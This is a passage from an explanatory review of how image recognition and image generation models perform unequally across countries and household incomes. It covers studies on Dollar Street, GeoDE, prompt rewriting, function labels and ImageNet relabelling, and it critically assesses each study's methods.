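Photographs therefore compete for places, and an oven in a rich home can push out a charcoal burner in a poor one. Dollar Street also has overlapping labels, such as "light sources" and "light sources (kitchen)", so a lamp that CLIP recognises perfectly well can lose its place to a lamp under another label. This lowers recall for every income group. It probably accounts for part of the most striking figure in the study, that CLIP missed 86.5% of all the photographs from the poorest quarter. (By coincidence, this is also the recall for "toilet paper" in the richest quarter.)

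"Toilet paper" is an extreme case, and the low figure for poor homes includes the families who use grass or leaves. But 137 of the 199 labels with photographs from all four income groups had a similar pattern of unequal recall. Seven of the ten countries with the worst recall were in Africa. Among the ten with the best, Guatemala was the only one with a low average income.

The poorest quarter also had the lowest average score with the two larger versions of CLIP. The gap between the poorest and richest quarters was 0.042 with the largest version, nearly twice the gap with the smallest. Scores from separately trained models are not on a common scale, so this does not show that larger models do worse on images from poor homes.

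### Sixteen ways a photograph can differ

Gustafson and colleagues studied how photographs differ in appearance to find out why models do worse on those from poor homes. They chose three typical pictures for each label. The annotators in South East Asia who checked the labels also compared each photograph with the typical ones and marked which of sixteen factors differed. The factors included pose, background, colour, texture, lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object).

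Annotators ticked 3.2 factors per photograph on average, and most factors were about as common in poor homes as in rich ones. The main exception was texture, which they ticked for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

The researchers then measured how strongly each factor went with a model's mistakes, using an error ratio:

error ratio = (share of misclassified photographs with the factor − share of all photographs with the factor) / share of all photographs with the factor

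The ratio measures how much more common a feature is among misclassified photographs than among all photographs. If annotators ticked texture for 5% of all photographs and 10% of the misclassified ones, the ratio would be (10 − 5)/5, or 1. If texture were equally common in both, it would be 0. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion and 0.73 for objects that looked smaller than usual. In photographs from low-income homes, it reached 1.7 for texture, and occlusion and darker lighting also had high ratios. In those from high-income homes, small objects had the highest ratio. Other models, including some with quite different designs and one group trained on up to a billion images, had similar weaknesses.

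Annotators ticked texture for only 10.2% of low-income photographs, so they can have ticked it for at most about 28% of the ones that CLIP got wrong. Despite the ratio of 1.7, most of CLIP's mistakes on photographs from poor homes had nothing to do with texture, at least as the annotators saw it.

The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers chose as typical the photographs that an existing recognition model had identified correctly with the most confidence. A stove that differs from the typical one is therefore partly a stove that differs from those models already recognise, so some link with models' errors was to be expected.

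Gustafson and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the number of training pictures under each label had only a weak one. The second check is limited because it ignores which homes the pictures came from. A training set could have thousands of pictures of stoves, nearly all of them gas hobs in American kitchens.

They also tested a remedy by comparing an ordinary model with one of the same design that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture. The second model was more accurate on low-income photographs with the texture tick (29.3% against 25.2%), on African photographs with the tick (21.6% against 18.6%) and over the whole dataset (33.0% against 32.2%). Only about one low-income photograph in ten had the tick, so the 4.1-point gain on those adds only about 0.4 points for low-income homes as a whole. Still,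 the annotators' notes pointed to a training method that helped, which most of the documentation in earlier sections has not been shown to do.

The dataset itself makes it hard to tell region from income. These are the numbers of photographs in each combination:

| Region | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
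| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

Dollar Street has no low-income photographs from Europe, so nobody can use it to compare poor European homes with poor African ones. More than half of its African photographs come from low-income homes, so a model's score for Africa largely reflects how well it recognises objects in those homes.

### GeoDE and the missing stoves

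*GeoDE* allows a more balanced comparison between regions, because its 61,940 photographs cover 40 kinds of object in roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, South-East Asia and West Asia. Its makers paid contributors through the crowdsourcing company Appen to take new phone photographs of objects requested by name, at a total cost of $1.08 per image. Each photograph had to show one object, clearly lit and filling at least a quarter of the frame, and Appen's staff checked the results.

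CLIP recognised 85.8% of the European photographs and 78.7% of the African ones, with the other regions in between. A model trained on ImageNet was less accurate overall, but it also did best on Europe and worst on Africa, with a gap of just over seven percentage points. To check whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, the researchers divided the photographs into six random groups 500 times and calculated how much accuracy varied. For 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range expected from chance. Under a stricter test that allowed for the number of objects, this was still true of 21 objects.

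CLIP's accuracy on some objects varied widely by region. It recognised more than 88% of fences in Europe but only about 60% of those in Africa and South-East Asia. It also tended to classify houses in Asia as religious buildings. Its accuracy across all regions was lowest for "dustbin", at 37.3%, but GeoDE has a separate label for "waste container", and a photograph of a bin could reasonably go under either.

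On GeoDE, CLIP's accuracy for "stove" was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. When contributors sent too few pictures of stoves, GeoDE's makers adopted a definition that named only electric, gas and induction cookers. The resulting pictures are still more varied than ImageNet's, and include the single-burner and two-burner stoves common in Africa and South-East Asia. But given this definition, a Nigerian contributor who cooked on charcoal would probably have photographed something else. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well CLIP recognises charcoal burners, and the true regional gap may be larger.

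GeoDE also has no record of household income. Its contributors needed a smartphone and an account with Appen, and they came mostly from three or four countries in each region. In Africa these were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. A seven-point gap between regions in these contributors' images could exist alongside a much bigger gap between rich and poor.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since

The income gap in object recognition has narrowed somewhat but is still large. *DINOv3* (2025) gives the clearest evidence, comparing three Meta models on Dollar Street using the same procedure. These models learn from images without accompanying text, unlike vision-language models such as CLIP.

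| Model | Accuracy, low income | Accuracy, middle income | Accuracy, high income | Income gap in points | Errors on low-income homes per error on high-income homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 3.3 |

The income gap shrank by 5.6 points from the first model to the last, but high-income homes had little room left for improvement. DINOv3 still makes more than three mistakes on poor homes for every one on rich homes, a slightly higher ratio than SEERv2's (last column). The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 19.7 points to 14.0.

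*STAMP* (2026) reports a contrary result. It proposes a method for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models the method rated as better were more accurate for all income groups, but their gains were larger for higher-income homes. However, the sample only included homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. This excludes the entire poorest quarter in the study by Nwatu and colleagues, where the problem was worst, so the result is weak evidence about the poorest homes.

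It is harder to say whether vision-language models have improved. Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP on Dollar Street again in 2025, and its scores again rose with income. Studies of newer models mostly group results by country and test something other than naming household objects. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested how well four models could identify where a photograph was taken. For cities in developing countries, accuracy in naming the city fell by 12.5% for the open model LLaVA but only 0.8% for Google's Gemini. A city's population made more difference than its wealth, with drops of 12.4% to 17.1% for less populous cities.

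*Rice-VL* (2025) also suggests that wealth is only part of the explanation. It tested six vision-language models on more than 28,000 questions about pictures from 11 South-East Asian countries. Accuracy was lower for both Timor-Leste, which is poor, and Brunei, which is one of the richest countries in the region. The two countries are small, and the web probably has few pictures of either.

The most recent of these tests, *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), is harder still. It tested 21 vision-language models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, with the images in each pair differing in one culturally important detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four, and four is offensive because the word for it sounds like the word for death. The model must classify each image as culturally significant, offensive or neutral,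 and scores only if it gets both right. Random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 25.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%, though neither is its maker's latest model. The models did worst on countries of the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya.

When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%, but it still got more than half the pairs wrong. A model may therefore recognise everything in a picture without knowing what it means to the people there. More than nine in ten of the images were generated or edited by AI, so the results may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

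### Generated pictures of 16 countries

Researchers can test image generators in a similar way, by asking for pictures of the same object in different countries. For *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) made 160,000 pictures of ten objects, such as houses, cars and stoves, in 16 countries. They used four openly available models, and each made 250 pictures of every object in every country.

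They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine the pictures. It gave each one a score from 1 to 5 for affluence and another for how well maintained the object looked. It also answered questions about details, such as what a house was made of. To measure variety, the researchers used

variety = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the answers given, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If there are four possible building materials and every house is brick, H is 0 and so is the score. If half the houses are brick and half are stone, e^H is 2 and the score is 1/3. If all four materials are equally common, the score is 1.

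Stable Diffusion 3.5, one of the four models, depicted 99% of Egyptian houses as stone and 88% of British ones as brick. Across all four models, 77% of pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia had an average affluence score of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

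Some of that difference is accurate, since the average Nigerian household is poorer than the average Japanese one. Basu and colleagues think pictures of each country should cover the full range from poor to rich, and all four models did badly by that standard. They also applied the measure to GeoDE's real photographs, which varied more than the generated pictures in their objects (0.60 against 0.44) and backgrounds (0.42 against 0.31) but had about the same spread of affluence. That similarity is weak evidence that the models represent affluence well, because the people who took GeoDE's photographs are unlikely to have covered the range from very poor to very rich.

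Newer models were no better. Variety in the objects fell from 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.40 in version 3.5. FLUX.1, also recent, made almost everything look prosperous and well kept, which reduced the differences between countries but also made the pictures more alike.

Gemini did the scoring, so its biases could affect the results. Basu and colleagues compared its scores with those of annotators from the countries concerned and found a rank correlation of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But they could not find annotators for Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria confirmed one of the study's main findings.

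*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a video generator. People gave its videos of tourist attractions broadly similar scores across continents. But the researchers ignored differences of less than one point, and the Americas averaged 3.62 against 2.93 for Asia, a gap nearly as large as the typical spread within each continent. Only eight of the attractions were in Africa. Famous landmarks are also among the most photographed things in any country, so a model could generate all of them accurately and still fail to generate an ordinary kitchen from the same country.

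### Stereotypes added before the image is made

Tests like these can reveal a gap but not its cause. A generator that fills its pictures of Egypt with pyramids might have learned from too many holiday photographs, and a better record of its training images could help to identify that problem. But the language of the prompt can also skew the pictures, as Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) found in *SoS*. They asked seven image generators for pictures of people from 171 cultural groups, such as "a German person", in 14 languages. For all but one generator, the pictures were on average closer to those typical of the prompt's language than to those typical of the group it named. Languages with a strong effect often produced stereotyped pictures. The study was mostly about people, with a further check on houses.

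Before making an image, commercial systems pass the user's prompt to a language model, which rewrites it, usually with more detail. Users typically cannot turn this off, and the companies' websites do not show them the new text. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They submitted each of 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", in English with no country, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

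Naming the United States changed the rewritten text least, followed by Britain, while naming Finland or the Middle Eastern and North African countries changed it most. Part of this difference may come from translation, which the American and British prompts did not need. The systems added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian scenes, and sombreros and cactuses to Mexican ones. The vocabulary was most repetitive for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, where 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of ten typical words, such as "snow" or "chalet", whatever the subject. These are rich countries, so this kind of stereotyping does not follow the income gap.

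Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting affected the pictures by giving both the original and the rewritten prompts to two open image models that do no rewriting of their own. Each model received both versions, so any consistent difference in its pictures had to come from the text. They had a vision-language model describe the pictures, then compared the words in the descriptions. With the rewritten prompts, kangaroos and the outback became typical of pictures of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of pictures of Britain. A score for how often a few typical words recurred across unrelated scenes rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one image model and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other.

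This is better causal evidence than any comparison between countries, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. But it is narrow: the main experiment covered the United States, Britain, Australia and India, with a smaller one on Switzerland, and used rewritten prompts from GPT-Image alone. The researchers also used the two open models in place of the commercial ones, so the experiment cannot show how much of the stereotyping in OpenAI's or Google's own pictures comes from prompt rewriting.

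None of this would appear in a datasheet for the image model's training pictures, because the rewriting happens after training, in a separate model. Adding thousands of photographs of Swiss offices to the training data to correct for too many chalets might change little, since the word "chalet" would still be in the prompt. More varied training pictures might help more for India, because both open image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. The rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

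## Changing the labels while the model stays the same

A model's score depends partly on the labels in the test, so researchers can raise or lower it by changing only the words. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP on Dollar Street using descriptions of what an object is for instead of names such as "bed". They present the work as following the 2023 recommendation to annotate diversity and subjectivity, which makes it the most direct test of that advice. It covers only diversity, because they first removed 21 subjective labels, leaving 270.

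### Two new labels for each photograph

The researchers kept each photograph's original label and added two more. One is a function label, which describes what the object is for. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to describe each of the 270 labels in one short sentence, giving it the example that a bed is an object that provides a place to sleep. They then deleted the object's name from each sentence, which left "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". Every photograph labelled "bed" gets this same function label, whatever it shows.

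The other new label names the object in the picture. The invented stove dataset needed a label like this. LLaVA, a vision-language model, wrote a caption for each photograph, and GPT-4 then picked out the object that fitted both the caption and the function. If the caption mentioned a straw mat and the function was sleeping, the photograph got the name "straw mat". The researchers checked entries at random and rewrote 1,458 names by hand, about 4% of the dataset's 38,479 photographs, including those for which the software had found no object. They do not report how often the remaining names are right.

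To check the functions, three participants from outside the team in each of seven countries (China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia) looked at 30 photographs and said whether the function described the picture. They said yes 90% of the time, ranging from 86.7% in Nigeria to 96.7% in Romania. Krippendorff's alpha for all the answers was only 0.27, mostly because nearly every answer was "yes".

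This check was weak because the question was easy. The function for toilet paper, "Object that provides a means to clean oneself", describes a roll of paper, a handful of grass and a bar of soap equally well, so participants could accept it for almost anything in a bathroom. They also judged only the functions, so nobody outside the team checked whether the object identified as a mat was one.

The Atlas is a public database drawn from these labels. It has 367 entries, each pairing one of 46 functions with one of 288 objects, grouped under seven areas of life such as hygiene, cooking and healing. Charcoal appears under two functions. A family in Malawi living on $84 a month cleans its teeth with it, and the photograph's original label is "toothpaste". A family in Togo burns it to cook, under the label "stove/hob". Each entry cites at least one published source, usually an ethnography, though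 89% cite only one. On the Atlas's website, Nwatu and colleagues sum up the idea as "What can you use this for?" and count more than 60 cultures, about the number of countries in Dollar Street.

### Mismatched labels and missing names

The researchers had GPT-4o compare each photograph's original label with the new name for the object. On average, 38.25% of the photographs under a label did not match it. Later in the paper, they give the same figure as the share of labels that are misaligned, which is a different quantity. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because a straw mat labelled "bed" counts as a mismatch but is the kind of diversity the project set out to record. The figure may also include cases where LLaVA described the wrong object in a cluttered room.

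Human annotators found fewer mismatches than GPT-4o. In the study by Gustafson and colleagues, annotators in South East Asia disagreed with 18.1% of the labels they checked. The two studies used different selections of photographs and different methods. The annotators looked at the picture and could decide that a mat on the floor was a bed, whereas GPT-4o compared two words.

To find out which objects other datasets overlook, Nwatu and colleagues searched the label lists of seven datasets for the 100 names that appeared least often in the Atlas, allowing for small differences in spelling. Open Images, with nearly 20,000 labels, had 61 of them. LVIS, with about 1,200 kinds of object, had 28. ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories had eight, and GeoDE had none. Thirty-four names were missing from all seven.

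Dollar Street's own list had only five of the 100 objects, although all 100 came from its photographs. A dataset can therefore contain pictures of an object that its list doesn't name, and Open Images may well contain charcoal stoves under "stove". The 34 include the bindi, the charpai (a woven bed common in South Asia) and the clay stove, but also the LED light, the laundry pod, the skylight and shaving foam, which are hardly neglected because of poverty. The researchers' notes suggest that several would match under a plainer word, such as "perfume" for "fragrance". The count is better evidence that labels are coarse than that datasets leave out poor people's belongings.

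### CLIP's recall with function labels

To test the function labels, the researchers used CLIP to score every photograph against two prompts, one with the original name and one with the function. With names, the average score rose with household income, and a line fitted across income bands had a slope of 0.004. The slope was 0.002 with functions.

They also compared recall. For each of the 270 labels, they measured the income gap, which is recall for the richer half of the photographs minus recall for the poorer half, and how much it shrank when they used the function. The median reduction was 6 percentage points. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 270 changes by size and compares the reductions with the increases, gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ that chance alone would produce such a pattern. With SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model from Google, the reduction was about 11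 points.

The result is real, but it did not depend on the detailed record. GPT-4o wrote each function from the label alone, so anyone with the list of 270 names could have written the same prompts without LLaVA's captions, the 1,458 corrections or the ethnographic sources. Nwatu and colleagues do not report scoring the photographs against the new object names, which would have been a more direct test of the recommendation. For the family that uses grass as toilet paper, that test would show whether CLIP recognises the grass once the label is "grass".

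Overall recall also fell with function labels. The label for "dishwasher" (an object that cleans dishes and utensils) retrieved photographs of cooking utensils, and the one for toilet paper retrieved cleaning equipment. The researchers think CLIP responds more to separate nouns than to the meaning of a whole phrase. Some of the loss may also come from Dollar Street's overlapping labels. For example, the label for "couch", "a place to sit and relax", retrieved an armchair, which counted as an error even though the description fits.

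### How an income gap can shrink while poor households lose

The income gap can shrink without the model recognising more of the things in poor homes. Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "bed", 50 from richer homes and 50 from poorer ones. The table gives an invented result for the plain name and three possible results for a new prompt.

| Prompt | Richer homes' beds found | Poorer homes' beds found | Income gap | Overall recall |
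|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 40 points | 60% |
| New prompt, case A | 38 (76%) | 21 (42%) | 34 points | 59% |
| New prompt, case B | 36 (72%) | 19 (38%) | 34 points | 55% |
| New prompt, case C | 39 (78%) | 26 (52%) | 26 points | 65% |

The gap shrinks by 6 points in both A and B, but CLIP finds one more bed from the poorer homes in A and one fewer in B. When the two halves are the same size, a 6-point drop in the gap means that recall for the poorer half changes by 3 − d points, where d is the number of points by which overall recall falls. Recall for poorer homes therefore rises only if overall recall falls by less than 3 points. Recall for richer homes falls in either case.

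The function labels narrowed the gap and lowered overall recall, so they resemble A or B. The 6 points are a median across labels, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide to the dataset as a whole. The significance test was about the gap and can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers show photographs from poor homes that CLIP found with the function and missed with the name, including stoves, couches and places where people in Burundi and Malawi get water. These chosen examples don't show how many other families' photographs dropped out of the results.

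There is better evidence for prompts that combine the name with the function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". With these, CLIP's average score hardly changed with income (the slope was −0.0002). Recall rose markedly for the poorer quarters of the photographs and fell slightly for the richer ones, as in case C. Keeping the name probably stops CLIP from matching photographs of cooking utensils, while the added phrase lets it match objects that look unlike the usual dishwasher. A photo search company could add such phrases to its users' searches without using annotators.

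### Adding a country or an income to the prompt

In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024) had already used Dollar Street to test extra wording other than descriptions of use, including country names ("This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon"), phrases about wealth ("from a rich country") and neutral phrases such as "from a home". They also translated the plain English prompt into 40 other languages. Most of their tests used NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, a vision-language model that handles 201 languages.

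The table gives recall for the plain English prompt, then the change in percentage points for each alternative. The columns are the same income quarters as in the 2023 study of CLIP.

| Prompt | Poorest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English (recall) | 22.4% | 35.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Translated, average of 40 languages | −2.2 | −4.9 | −7.8 | −7.5 |
| With the name of a poor country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
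| With the name of a rich country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| With a phrase such as "a poor country" | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| With a phrase such as "a rich country" | +2.9 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −6.6 |
| With a neutral phrase | +1.5 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −5.2 |

All six alternatives narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest quarters. Translation narrowed it by 5.3 points although recall fell for everyone, which is an example of case B in real data. The neutral phrases narrowed it by 6.7 points. This suggests that some of the effect of function labels could come from adding almost any words, but it doesn't explain that effect, because the Atlas experiments used different models and measured the gap differently. Comparing function labels with neutral phrases of the same length would show whether the added words alone have an effect.

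Oddly, the phrase "a rich country" improved results for the poorest homes and worsened them for the richest, although the overall effects of the "rich" and neutral phrases were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plain prompt matches the model's learned standard for an object, which comes mostly from well-off homes, and that any extra detail moves the search away from it. Longer prompts may also simply make the ranking less accurate, in which case richer homes had more correct results to lose, and other photographs would replace them.

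The largest gains came when the prompt named a country and recall was measured only on photographs from that country's poorer homes. Recall rose in 38 of 42 countries. The average over 39 countries rose from 30.3% to 41.6% with the multilingual model and from 25.4% to 45.0% with CLIP. Adding the names of Liberia and Cameroon to the prompt let the model find photographs of leaves labelled "toilet paper" that it had missed with the plain prompt.

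These figures probably overstate how much better the model recognises the objects. Each search returns a fixed number of photographs. If the number for cutlery is 300, searching for "cutlery from Cameroon" might fill the results with Cameroonian kitchens, plates and stoves. These would include nearly all of Cameroon's cutlery, so recall for Cameroon would be excellent even if the model could not tell forks from plates. The search is still an improvement for somebody who wants Cameroonian cutlery, but it helps only people who name the country, and it pushes out photographs from elsewhere.

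The benefit was also mostly limited to photographs from Africa. For photographs from poorer African homes, African country names raised recall by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.7 points for those in the poorest countries. For poorer homes in Asia and the Americas, country names from the same continent lowered recall by about 2 points.

In 35 of 39 countries, the model found fewer of the poorer homes' belongings when the prompt was translated into the local language than when it was in English. The exceptions were French for Burkina Faso, Hausa for Nigeria, Urdu for Pakistan and Swahili for Tanzania, and none of them gained more than 1.5 points. Nwatu and colleagues attribute this partly to machine translation and partly to the small amount of training text in these languages. A model with little training in a family's language can't make much use of the family's word for its stove, though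 recording that word may still be worthwhile.

The researchers suggest using these prompts to choose photographs when balancing a dataset. LAION's builders used CLIP scores to decide which web pictures to keep, so choosing pictures with a different prompt could keep a photo of a charcoal burner that "a photo of a stove" would have excluded. This would change the training data, but it could not add pictures that nobody has taken.

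### Descriptions written for each country

In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) had CLIP choose one of 95 labels for each of 23,114 Dollar Street photographs, so recognising a Malawian bed did not stop it from recognising a French one. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages recall across the 95 labels so that common objects don't dominate the score.

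They also came closer to recording how an object varies between countries, except that a language model wrote the record. They asked GPT-3 which visual features would help someone recognise an object in a particular country, and gave it the example of a Japanese bathtub, which is short and deep and may be made of wood. For homes in Jordan, GPT-3 mentioned sandy-coloured stucco walls. They put each feature in a separate prompt and averaged the scores of a label's prompts, so a home in Jordan could still score well if its walls were white.

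| Prompt | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 55.5% |
| General description | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Name and country | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| Description for the country | 65.2% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| Country and its description | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

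The results are for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. With the last prompt, accuracy rose by 3.9 points for Africa and 1.2 for Europe, so the gap between them shrank from 17.4 to 14.7 points. This is a better way to narrow the gap than any in the previous table, because accuracy rose for both continents. But with a smaller version, ViT-B/32, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Europe and 1.6 for Africa, so the gap barely changed.

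Most of the improvement in the table did not depend on country-specific knowledge. General descriptions, the same for the whole world, raised overall accuracy by 1.3 points, and descriptions written for each country raised it by 1.5. The difference was larger with ViT-B/32, where the general descriptions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and the country-specific ones raised it by 0.9. Local detail seems to help by about a point at most.

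GPT-3's descriptions may also be wrong. It mentioned mud and bright colours mostly for African homes, which may be accurate for some villages but a stereotype of Nairobi. Buettner and colleagues acknowledge that its knowledge can be biased or invented, and they want future work to involve people in each country. CLIP can also give one feature too much weight, as when it classified a photograph of a bed as a "rug". People who live with these objects might write better descriptions, but this experiment did not compare their descriptions with GPT-3's.

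In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted the prompts automatically. They replaced the words "a photo of a" with four lists of numbers, which a training procedure tuned on 16 European photographs per label while CLIP itself stayed fixed. Tuning on European pictures risks making the labels too European. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving away from GPT-3's descriptions of the same object in 49 countries outside Europe:

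total loss = classification error + 4 × (1 − average cosine similarity between each label's vector and its described vector)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the tuned labels drift further from the descriptions. With it, accuracy on African photographs reached 57.2%, compared with 46.9% for the plain prompt. Tuning on European pictures without the penalty reached 53.9%, so most of the gain came from the tuning itself, and the descriptions added the rest. Prompts tuned with the penalty also did better than prompts tuned on 12 photographs per label, 1,140 in all, from the African, Asian and American countries where the test took place.

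The descriptions barely narrowed the accuracy gap between low- and high-income homes. Compared with tuning alone, they raised accuracy by 2.5 points for low-income homes, 2.4 for middle-income homes and 2.1 for high-income homes.

### Correcting ImageNet's labels

The experiments so far changed the wording of the prompt and kept the original labels as the correct answers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) changed the answers instead. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, which researchers have used to compare recognition models for more than a decade, and called the result ReImageNet.

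Their annotators first looked at all the pictures under a word and wrote down what the word meant in practice, whereas the original annotators had checked whether each picture matched a given word. The category "ear, spike" is supposed to mean the grain-bearing tip of a cereal plant, but most of its pictures show corn. Where the name was misleading, the team usually changed it and kept the pictures. Annotators then drew a box around each object that a person would notice immediately, and gave it every label that applied.

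About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 3.8% of the pictures, nothing belongs to the 1,000 categories, and in the other 8.3%, the picture shows at least one of the categories but not the one on its label. A third of the pictures (33.3%) have more than one correct label, whereas earlier relabelling projects put that share between 11.0% and 21.6%. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions, since Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to find every visible object, however small.

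They then marked existing models against the new labels. No model changed, but the scores did.

| Model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with new labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | +2.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 |
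| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.1 |

GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training labels. They have probably picked up some of its labelling patterns, such as which of several objects its builders tended to name, and so lose an advantage when the labels improve. The old labels can therefore understate how well a model recognises objects if it learned their names from other data.

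The new test also favours higher scores because a model gets credit for any correct label, so a picture with five labels is easier than it was with one. The software suggestions shown to annotators may also raise scores. These came from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in a second round of checking, which is still under way, they come from multimodal language models. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures, annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to theirs, in about half the cases where it had disagreed with them. This probably corrected many real mistakes, but models of the same kind then gained the most from the new labels, and some of that gain may arise because similar models tend to give similar answers. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

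ReImageNet is much weaker as a record of cultural diversity. Its seven annotators came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. They varied in age and education, and one or more knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. They read online about things outside their experience, such as the abaya, a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world. The researchers list the annotators' shared European background as a limitation. They also gave the same pictures to several annotators without telling them, and asked anyone who fell below the expected standard to revise their work. These checks make labels more consistent but remove disagreement, as do the quality checks that practitioners described to Kapania and colleagues.

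The annotators also had to keep to the 1,000 existing categories. They could rename a category, but they could not label an object that fitted none of them. If nothing in a picture fitted, they marked it "None of ImageNet classes" and it was not scored. A picture of a clay pot that keeps food cool could therefore be excluded from the test. ImageNet does not record household income, so the new scores cannot show whether better labels help models more with the belongings of rich or poor families.

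## Training models on more varied images and captions

A longer prompt or a corrected test label can raise a model's score without changing the model. To change what it can recognise, researchers have to retrain it. They have done this with photographs from poorer homes, with captions in languages other than English, and by giving some pictures more weight than others. Most of these changes helped the regions or households where models performed worst. But nearly all of them added new pictures, so they are weak evidence about whether better labels alone would help.

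### Fine-tuning on Dollar Street

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tried it when they released Dollar Street for machine learning. They matched 96 of its labels to ImageNet categories, which left 21,536 photographs, and used 60% of these for training. They kept each family's photographs together, so no home appeared in both training and testing.

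The researchers first tested seven kinds of model trained on ImageNet. On average, the right label was among a model's first five guesses for 18.0% of photographs from the poorest quarter of homes and 57.4% from the richest. They then fine-tuned one of the models, a ResNet, on the Dollar Street training photographs. Its accuracy averaged 75.0%, and they describe it as consistent across the four income groups. If accuracy for the poorest quarter was near that average, it rose by more than 50 points, and accuracy for the richest quarter rose too.

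This was the largest gain of any experiment in this section, but it probably overstates what the model learned. The training and test photographs came from the same project and used the same list of labels, and the researchers did not test the fine-tuned model on any other dataset. The task may also have become easier. Fine-tuning usually involves replacing a model's last layer with one for the new labels. If the researchers did this, the fine-tuned model chose among 96 labels, while the other models chose among 1,000.

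Fine-tuning also taught the model how the families use words. After training on enough photographs of straw mats labelled "bed", a model will answer "bed" for a straw mat, which it is unlikely to have learned from ImageNet. Some of the gain must come from seeing the mats and some from learning what their owners call them, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

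*DataComp* (2023) compares ways of choosing web images for training. Its models, trained on web data alone, had a smaller gap for the worst-served group than a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but were less accurate than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street.

### Making poor homes' photographs count for more

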